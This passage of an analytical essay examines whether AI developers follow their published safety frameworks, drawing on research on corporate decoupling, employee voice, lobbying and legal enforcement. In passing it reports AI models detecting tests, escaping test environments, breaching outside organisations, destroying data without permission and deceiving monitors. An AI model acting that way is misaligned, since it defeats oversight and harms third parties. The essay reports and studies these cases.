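More disclosure would help with secrecy and mismatched tests, but Rost argues that it helps only up to a point. Courts could largely solve the secrecy of sentencing software by ordering its owner to reveal the method. Some recent AI models, however, detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and access to the weights and training logs does not fix that. Rost rated all six cases alone and couldn't separate the effect of more capable models from the effect of weaker institutions, so the overall pattern is a hypothesis. Test detection is a problem whether or not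 the pattern holds, because a developer could publish every result honestly and still give a false picture of how its model behaves in use.

### Safety indices and pledged resources

Without an outcome measure, outsiders have turned to substitutes such as safety indexes, which grade developers against each other. In the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade. Anthropic received the highest grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. The graders rely mostly on companies' publications and questionnaire answers, so they can judge how much a developer reveals, but they have nothing like Trucost's estimates to show whether it has left out what matters.

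An overall grade also lets strength in one area hide weakness in another. A developer with a good whistleblowing policy and poor security may get the same grade as one with the reverse, although the risks are quite different. As with Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, a low mark may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. An index is more useful for tracking one developer over time, especially on matters that graders can check themselves, such as whether it published its test results on the day of a release or weeks later.

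Another substitute is the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety. In the best-known pledge of this kind, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised the team it later disbanded 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Because the pledge specified an amount and a period, it looked as easy to check as a stock buyback.

But OpenAI didn't publish the total or report how much the team used. The promise was also for a fifth of the July 2023 total, while developers' computing power was growing quickly. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 7 per cent of it after one year and 2 per cent after two. In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team as saying it had never come close to receiving its share.

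If OpenAI had kept the pledge, outsiders would have learned how much it spent but not what it achieved, so means-ends decoupling would still have been possible. Developers also decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could raise its safety spending or its count of safety staff by relabelling product work. A pledge would be more informative if the developer defined safety work in advance and reported both its safety spending and its total spending every quarter, as companies now report buybacks.

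### Counting incidents

Incidents are AI's closest equivalent to emissions, because something has actually gone wrong. In 2026 there were suddenly many. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* mentions cases of test models escaping from closed environments to probe outside networks, and of coding agents destroying data without permission. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

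The number of incidents that outsiders hear about depends on how many occur, how many the developer notices and how many it reveals. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, notices eight and publishes all of them. A second has thirty, notices six and publishes three. The second looks less than half as dangerous, although it had three times as many incidents. If it then installed better monitoring and started publishing everything, its published count would rise sharply even though its conduct had improved.

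A developer that expects outsiders to compare raw incident counts therefore has a reason not to look closely for incidents. For the same reason, disclosing an incident that nobody else would have found is fairly good evidence of honesty. Disclosure is much weaker evidence when the victim has already noticed, since the developer may only be trying to publicize its own account. Anthropic's disclosure of three breaches is stronger evidence if the victims didn't know about them.

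The details of an incident are often more useful than the number of incidents. An outsider can ask how long the developer took to notice, whether a safeguard in its framework should have prevented the incident, and whether the same failure happened again. A second escape by a route the developer said it had closed would be strong evidence of decoupling, even if the developer had few incidents overall.

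### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks give every model the same test, which avoids the problem of developers writing their own. But *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that many safety benchmarks largely measure models' general capabilities. Across dozens of chat models, scores on many common safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training.

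If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a developer could report better scores every year simply by training larger models. With a correlation of 0.8, capability would account for 64 per cent of the variation in scores (0.8 squared), and the useful part is the remaining variation. Suppose a developer's new model scores 80, up from 70 for its previous one, while other models of equal capability average 83. The developer can truthfully announce a ten-point gain, but its new model scores three points lower on safety than its capability would predict.

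Ren and other researchers published MASK, the honesty benchmark on which xAI set its 50 per cent limit, the following year. Because it checks a model's statements against the model's own beliefs, knowing more facts doesn't by itself improve the score. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. xAI couldn't rely on passing just by building a bigger model, so its choice of benchmark counts slightly in its favour, despite the exemption it claimed for a coding model.

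A benchmark separated from capability in this way still measures only the model, not whether the developer delayed a release or protected the weights. Developers also know the public benchmarks in advance and can train for them.

### Lobbying as conduct

Climate researchers face a similar problem with companies that promise to cut their emissions to zero by 2050, because nobody can check the result for decades. Some look instead at what those companies ask governments to do now. The research group InfluenceMap, for instance, grades companies on how they and their trade associations try to influence climate policy. If a company praises emissions cuts in its annual report but lobbies against a carbon tax, the mismatch is evidence about its sincerity that doesn't depend on measuring its emissions.

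This method suits AI developers because they have lobbied heavily, while few of their if-then commitments have been triggered. Supporting a law that would bind the company also risks more than publishing a framework, which the company can rewrite. But a large developer might support strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, and a developer that cares about safety might oppose a bill because it is badly written. The details of what a company asks for are therefore more informative than whether it says it favours regulation.

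Outsiders rarely see those details, but in October 2026 they saw Anthropic's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would require developers to have safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The argument was mostly about enforcement and state laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics in a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

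| Subject | Leaked draft | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Will rewrite this so that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators |
| Halting a model | Only the Commerce Department may seek this, by asking a federal judge | Courts guard against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power |
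| Level of danger required | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Taken from California law, and probably due for review |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Considering how to stop developers shopping for lenient evaluators |

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer thought Anthropic's draft was weaker because it made models much harder to block and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

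Bullock's overall verdict was milder. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving evaluators access to information and employing them continuously. But he thought a bill written in October should go further than one written in July, because politicians had become more willing to act.

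### Claims and requests compared

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted that Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Whether the draft bill contradicts this depends on whether it counts as a strong law. Anthropic had a reason to be cautious about the power to halt models that was largely unrelated to how much it cares about safety. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse.

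thezvi read the same clause as a sign that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a lack of enforcement against everyone. Both motives would produce the same request, so the clause hardly helps to choose between them.

The clause on evaluators is more revealing, because the draft would have removed state rules on outside evaluation without replacing them with federal standards. Distrust of the president might explain why Anthropic didn't want the Commerce Department to write those standards, but Congress could have written them into the bill or left the states' rules alone. On outside evaluation, the draft would have required less oversight than Anthropic's public position implied.

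Cimino defended the draft by saying that it went to only a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wants in law. He also noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't limit regulation. thezvi replied that a bill a company circulates is its request, and that conceding so much before bargaining starts makes little sense. Anthropic's offer to restore the states' role in setting standards for evaluators addresses the most revealing clause. But the offer came after the leak, when even an indifferent company would have wanted to end the criticism. The wording of the next draft will be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its promise to change the clause.

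Part of the draft went further than one might have expected Anthropic to accept a year earlier. Cimino said a court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. thezvi called this a big improvement but complained that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people. That objection applies to the power to halt a model. By Cimino's account, the draft separately required developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems.

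Political spending is a rougher way to compare developers. Meta put $65 million into its political campaign on AI for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi, who described the money as opposing regulation. A company can sincerely want to govern itself through a safety framework and still oppose laws, but one that does both keeps the freedom to rewrite its own rules. The withdrawal is hard to interpret, because Meta may have changed its mind about regulation or just concluded that it was losing.

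## Employees as an audience that can tell policy from practice

Outsiders study lobbying and benchmarks because they can't watch a developer at work, as its employees can. The engineers who build a misuse filter know whether it was ready before the release, and the testers know whether anyone asked for their results. The investors in Westphal and Zajac's study could not tell which pay plans companies actually used, but the companies' payroll staff could have.

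Employees can also punish a gap between policy and practice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a declining organisation and complaining about it. An AI researcher can do either, and can also refuse to work on a project. Some researchers joined partly because of their company's safety policy, so if the company ignores the policy, it breaks a promise it used to hire them.

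### Staff who did not accept the gap

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, rule-based way of allocating money, but its officials went on using their own judgement. The agency also hired new people, whose beliefs led them to favour the rules. As these recruits grew in number and influence, the agency began to follow the policy it had adopted years earlier.

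The agency's leaders could bring this about without becoming sincere themselves, by hiring people who believed in the policy and letting some of them gain authority. An AI developer that wrote its framework for publicity might get the same result by hiring safety researchers to make the framework look convincing. But this was a single agency, where the change took years and depended on the recruits gaining authority, which safety staff may never do.

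A company can also fail because its employees resist it, even when the public accepts it. In *Difficult Decoupling*, Turco (2012) studied "Motherhood, Inc.", a company offering support and services to new mothers. Earlier research had found that such businesses struggle because the public dislikes seeing private life turned into a market. In this case the public accepted the business, but employees resisted it and it failed. Turco argues that such a business needs decoupling to succeed, but that decoupling can make employees harder to win over.

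Not all employees object when practice falls short of policy. *Resisting change*, a theoretical study, links people's reactions to whether they identify with the organisation, the outside demand, or both. It advises managers to explain to employees why efficiency matters more than changes imposed from outside. An AI developer could do this by arguing that a careful company must stay at the frontier to have any influence, which many safety researchers already accept. Employees who believe this may think their company was right to miss a commitment.

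### When staff see a compliance programme as a facade

An ignored policy can do more harm inside a company than no policy. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, examined widespread deceptive selling at a large financial services firm in the American life insurance industry. The firm had a compliance programme, but it was disconnected from the core business of selling. The programme made the firm look legitimate while deceptive selling became routine. The firm eventually lost its reputation outside the company as well.

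This weakens the case for relying on employees as a check. Many of the firm's staff must have known how it sold its policies, because they sold them, yet the deception had time to become normal.

MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, studied 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. At companies that did not put their ethics programmes into practice, staff were more likely to see the programme as illegitimate, to feel that the company had broken its side of an unwritten bargain, and to be cynical about the company. They also behaved less ethically. The direction of cause is uncertain, because cynical employees may judge a genuine programme harshly.

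Employees' contempt for a compliance programme is weak evidence that its leaders are insincere, because the programme may get in the employees' way. Salespeople under pressure have an obvious reason to think compliance is nonsense, and engineers trying to finish a training run may dismiss a safety test as theatre because it delays them by a week. NYU's *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?* describes how influential colleagues can spread their own rationalisations through a group when supervision is weak.

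Ethics and compliance officers often struggle for standing among their colleagues. *Legitimating the legitimate* found that most of those it studied got their jobs because the organisation needed to answer challenges from outside, and then faced serious doubts about their role inside it. Some won acceptance through their own efforts. Safety teams at AI developers are in a similar position, so an outsider learns little from knowing that one exists and more from knowing whether product managers wait for its approval.

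### Recruitment at AI developers

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "Race to the Top".

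Developers probably have a strong reason to care what researchers think of them, because few people can do the work and companies pay heavily to hire them. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were.

Amodei's account is hard to check because he doesn't name the practices or the companies. He heard only from people who had chosen Anthropic, and he published the account in the month the company sold shares to the public. Recruiters at rival companies could say whether candidates gave these reasons.

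Even if he is right, the pressure may reward appearances. A candidate can read a rival's safety framework but can't see how the rival works before joining, so the rival's easiest response is to publish a better framework, much as companies once pleased investors by announcing pay plans. Researchers who move between developers let candidates learn the truth sooner, because a candidate with a friend inside can ask.

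The effect of employees on a developer's choice can be worked out with the earlier example, in which complying cost 8 units, revising openly cost 3, and a silent breach that outsiders would probably miss cost only 1 on average. Now suppose that employees are certain to notice, and that resignations and lost recruits cost the developer another S units. A silent breach then costs

1 + S

and the developer does better to revise openly once S is more than 2. Staff don't have to be very angry to prevent a silent breach. To make the developer comply, though, they would have to punish a silent breach by more than 7 units and an open revision by more than 5. Staff who would resign over deception but accept an honest change of policy can keep a developer truthful without keeping it to its original promise.

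A written framework may also help employees who want to object. *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, a 2026 conference paper based on interviews with employees and labour activists in technology and media, found that many workers believed strongly in their work but doubted their managers' intentions. They cited industry norms to justify protest. A safety framework gives employees more exact commitments to cite, published by their own company.

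### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signers, and thezvi counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

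Employees at the biggest AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development if necessary. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated the request, reporting that they wanted the government to slow development so that safety could catch up. thezvi, who supported the letter, thought the organisers had worded it so that people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come or on how serious the danger was.

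The signers disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from their published comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis.

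Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. According to Gold, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. An employee risks very little by agreeing with the chief executive, and the signers made no request of their employers, so the letter is almost no evidence of whether any one developer follows its framework.

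Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a greater risk in another letter that year. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that they wanted limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept a US government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Because they were objecting to business their own companies apparently wanted, the letter is better evidence of what staff will resist, although it concerns military contracts rather than safety frameworks.

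In the one passage of the July letter that bears on the frameworks, the signers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI put it more strongly in a comment quoted by Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". At the time, OpenAI's framework committed it to halt development of a model at the Critical level if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it required if a rival developed or released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, but otherwise the promise did not depend on anyone else stopping. Insiders who doubted that any company would stop alone were in effect doubting promises of this kind.

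Employees' doubt that their companies can slow down alone deserves some weight, because they know their employers. It deserves less when executives express it, since it also gives them a convenient excuse. According to Axios, OpenAI had already paused training that month without waiting for anyone else, though the attack on Hugging Face had given it other reasons to pause.

The letter may matter more for its effect on employees than for what it revealed to outsiders. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Someone who fears being the only one to object now has a list of colleagues with similar worries. The organisers of the military letter reasoned the same way, writing that pressure on the companies works only if "none of us know where the others stand".

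### Shares, secrecy and departures

Employees who own shares in a developer lose money if their objections reduce its value. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may have had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that explained itself badly. But the staff reversed the decision of a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its investors.

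A stock market listing changes these incentives in both directions. Before a listing, staff can rarely sell their shares, and leaving early means giving up those they have not yet earned. A listing makes it easier to sell and leave, usually after a wait of about six months. It also gives their shares a daily price, so employees who complain in public can see what it costs them. But owning shares does not always discourage caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay in training.

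Secrecy inside a company reduces the number of employees who can compare policy with practice. Someone working on a chatbot's user interface may know no more about the security of the model weights than a member of the public. Stricter safety frameworks make this worse, because good security limits access to the most dangerous models and to the details of how the company protects them. A developer could therefore reduce the number of informed employees in good faith.

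The employees who care most about a safety framework are also likely to be the first to leave if the developer neglects it. Hirschman noticed this pattern among customers. Those who care most about quality are the first to go elsewhere, and they would have been the most effective at complaining. Suppose a developer has 400 employees who worry that it is neglecting its framework and 600 who do not. Each year, 30 per cent of the worried employees and 10 per cent of the others leave, nobody changes their mind, and the company does not replace those who leave. After one year, the worried share of the staff falls from 40 per cent to about 34 per cent.

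| Year | Worried staff at the start | Other staff at the start | Worried staff who leave that year | Worried share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 120 | 40% |
| 2 | 280 | 540 | 84 | 34% |
| 3 | 196 | 486 | 59 | 29% |
| 4 | 137 | 437 | 41 | 24% |

The number of worried people who leave falls by about two thirds, and a staff survey would show confidence rising from 60 to 76 per cent, even though the company has not improved. New recruits could restore the balance, as they did in the agency Tilcsik studied, but a developer with a poor reputation for safety will attract fewer recruits who would do so.

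The July letter could help measure this. Its signers gave their names and employers, so in a year or two researchers could compare the share of signers who had left each company with the share of colleagues in similar jobs who had left. If signers left one developer much faster than they left the others, that would be a warning about the developer and a sign that its remaining staff were becoming a less critical audience.

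### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Reorganising a safety team can have much the same effect as losing its members. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down in July 2026, the company replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

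The two sides agree on more than these statements suggest. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times had described OpenAI giving responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, though Constantin's publication admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

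Constantin's main concern was that no single team now has an overall view. This could matter where a commitment depends on several risks at once. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was about whether OpenAI had to add extra safeguards for a model skilled in cyberattacks, or only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. If one group assesses hacking and another assesses autonomy, somebody has to combine the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may do this, but it depends on evidence from other staff.

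Splitting a team by subject can also be sensible. Biologists and security engineers have little to teach each other, and a cyber assessor may get better information by sitting with the people who build cyber tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, a reason unrelated to safety. A month later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, so the reorganisation had not stopped it from reaching an inconvenient conclusion about cybersecurity. Outsiders will learn more by comparing the next few system cards (the reports that accompany new models) with earlier ones, to see whether OpenAI still runs the same tests and still assesses dangers that span more than one team's subject.

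### Resignations, and what silence hides

Outsiders can learn little by counting resignations from a small team, because its turnover is mostly random. If 15 per cent of researchers leave an ordinary technical team each year, a team of 20 will lose five or more in about one year in six by chance. Fast-growing companies also lose early employees when the founders change how they run the company, whether or not the change concerns safety.

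The reasons employees give for leaving are more informative, especially when outsiders can compare them with other evidence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the OpenAI team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had struggled to get what it needed. Fortune's reporting on the unkept pledge soon supported his account. Outsiders can investigate a departing employee's claim if it names a missed commitment, a date and a model, but they cannot check a general loss of trust, though it may be justified. Leike later joined Anthropic, a rival with a reason to encourage such criticism, but this does not affect his specific claim about computing power.

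An employee's criticism is also more credible if they gave up a lot to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing an agreement not to criticise the company, and he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to take back departing employees' equity, the company said it would not do so and dropped the terms. Few people would risk such a loss to publicise a trivial complaint. A researcher who sells their shares, resigns and moves to a better-paid job sends a much weaker signal, even if they say the same things.

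Employees' silence is harder to interpret. Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* describes a study by Niki den Nieuwenboer, João da Cunha and Linda Treviño of a telecommunications company with 10,000 employees. One researcher spent 15 months there observing managers and sales staff who had targets they could not reasonably meet. Middle managers pressed their teams to fake the figures and hid this from senior managers, who believed the unit was doing well. According to Carrier Management's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees to Deceive* (2017), many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along, some only because they did not want to lose their jobs.

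When an AI developer sets a deadline for its safety tests, an executive who sees only that every team reported finishing them may sincerely believe, and say in public, that the company follows its framework.

Public silence from employees is only weak evidence that a developer is following its safety framework. Suppose the chance of a year without public complaints is 95 per cent if the developer is following its framework and 70 per cent if it is not, because staff are afraid, uninformed or content. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the developer is following it should rise only to about 58 per cent after a quiet year. A public complaint specific enough to be more than a grudge should lower their confidence from 50 to about 14 per cent. If the company punished critics and so raised the 70 per cent to 90, a quiet year would raise their confidence only to about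 51 per cent.

A developer that wants its employees' silence to count in its favour can make it less risky for them to speak. It could release current and former staff from any agreement not to criticise its safety practices and promise in writing that they won't lose their shares for speaking out. It could also tell outsiders how many people have access to its test results. Whistleblower law matters too, because the company's promises protect staff only as long as the company keeps them.

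## Outside inspection and legal enforcement

Employees can see when a company departs from its policy, but the company can ignore or fire them. Inspectors and courts are harder to ignore. In the 1990s the American chemical industry adopted a long safety code without outside inspection or legal enforcement, so its record shows what a voluntary policy achieved on its own.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

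After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Favourable opinion fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

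King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions, and covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a factory of a given size and product would normally release in that year:

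relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for its size and industry

A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, and its improvement was the fall in that average from one year to the next. King and Lenox compared members with non-members, allowing for size, starting emissions and how well known the company was. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name.

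Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, by a difference of 0.045 a year on a scale where annual changes typically varied by about 0.40. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

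A before-and-after comparison gave a similar result. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. Campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Total weighted emissions nearly halved over the period, so many members could truthfully have announced large cuts that had little to do with Responsible Care.

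The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their line of business. King and Lenox thought membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer tell them from good ones. But members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them less room to improve.

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". As a contrasting case, they cited nuclear power, where the operators' own safety institute had twice given its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

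The chemical industry later moved in that direction. By 2002 it had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King then reported more favourable results in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, finding that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. Outside checks may explain this, but the programme had changed in several ways at once.

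### When companies keep promises to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies' promises to regulate themselves work. It studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and a company that uses this policy commits to keep looking for them.

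Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The study found strong evidence of this for plants with clean records and none for plants with bad ones.

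Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, says the result shows that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their threats. This is compatible with King and Lenox's emphasis on penalties, because an EPA inspector who finds a violation can start a case without first threatening anyone.

Self-reporting is a poor substitute for inspection. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 study of the EPA's policy on self-reported violations, found that the violations companies reported were typically minor. Compared with those EPA inspectors found, they more often concerned paperwork and less often emissions. In its report on its first year under its safety framework, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished tests three days late. The report looks much like the companies' disclosures to the EPA, but there are no inspector's findings to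 compare it with.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 was the first American law to require safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The main duties in both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
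| Framework | Publish one and follow it; explain any material change within 30 days | Publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | The same |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
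| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for dealing with the gravest risks | Leaves them to the state's general employment law |

According to CSIS, legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement in a law it approved in 2026. California's attorney general has no routine power to inspect a developer under SB 53. He relies on developers' reports, whistleblowers and the information he can demand after opening an investigation.

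SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who saw a breach might have to rely on general employment law. The act forbids retaliation against covered employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

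The penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A developer that obeys the law probably does so for other reasons, such as fear of the publicity and shareholder lawsuits that would follow a finding against it.

California has begun to enforce safety promises by another route. On 16 November 2026, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging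 Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI's models in fact "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

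OpenAI has already told investigators at the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported those cases itself, so the true number may be higher.

### Promising less in an enforceable document

Enforcement can also make companies promise less. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and security, but it sets no minimum for any of them. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a weaker framework.

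Suppose a company gains 2 units of goodwill by making a detailed promise. A careful company fails to keep the promise 20 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one fails 60 per cent of the time. If a company that fails loses 3 units of goodwill through bad publicity, the careful company gains 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units on average and the indifferent one gains 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, so both make the promise. The table adds legal penalties to this example.

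| Cost of a failure | Careful company's gain | Indifferent company's gain | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (publicity only) | 1.4 | 0.2 | Both |
| 8 (moderate penalty) | 0.4 | −2.8 | Only the careful one |
| 13 (heavy penalty) | −0.6 | −5.8 | Neither |

A moderate penalty makes the promise a costly signal of the kind Spence described. A heavy one leads even the careful company to withdraw it. Either company can also avoid the penalty by putting the detailed promise in a separate voluntary document, where it would still lose only 3 for a failure. Both would do so, and the promise would again provide no information.

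Anthropic made this kind of separation shortly before SB 53 took effect by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and two months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from that policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

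Anthropic presented the separation differently, saying that the compliance framework would meet its duties under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be, including where that went beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company still learning how to test its models will want to change its methods without risking a lawsuit each time. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that the law does not prescribe specific standards, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good ones.

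That defence is stronger for experimental commitments than for established ones. Anthropic had been running its ASL-3 filters for about seven months when it wrote the compliance framework, so it could have bound itself to keep them. If Anthropic saw the framework as a starting point, it should add safeguards as they prove workable. If the framework still contained few safeguards years later, that would support Gallagher's reading.

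OpenAI has since made a similar separation. In February, critics accused it of violating SB 53 by breaking its Preparedness Framework, and in May it issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. The order of events fits the model, although lawyers might have advised separating the documents even without the accusation.

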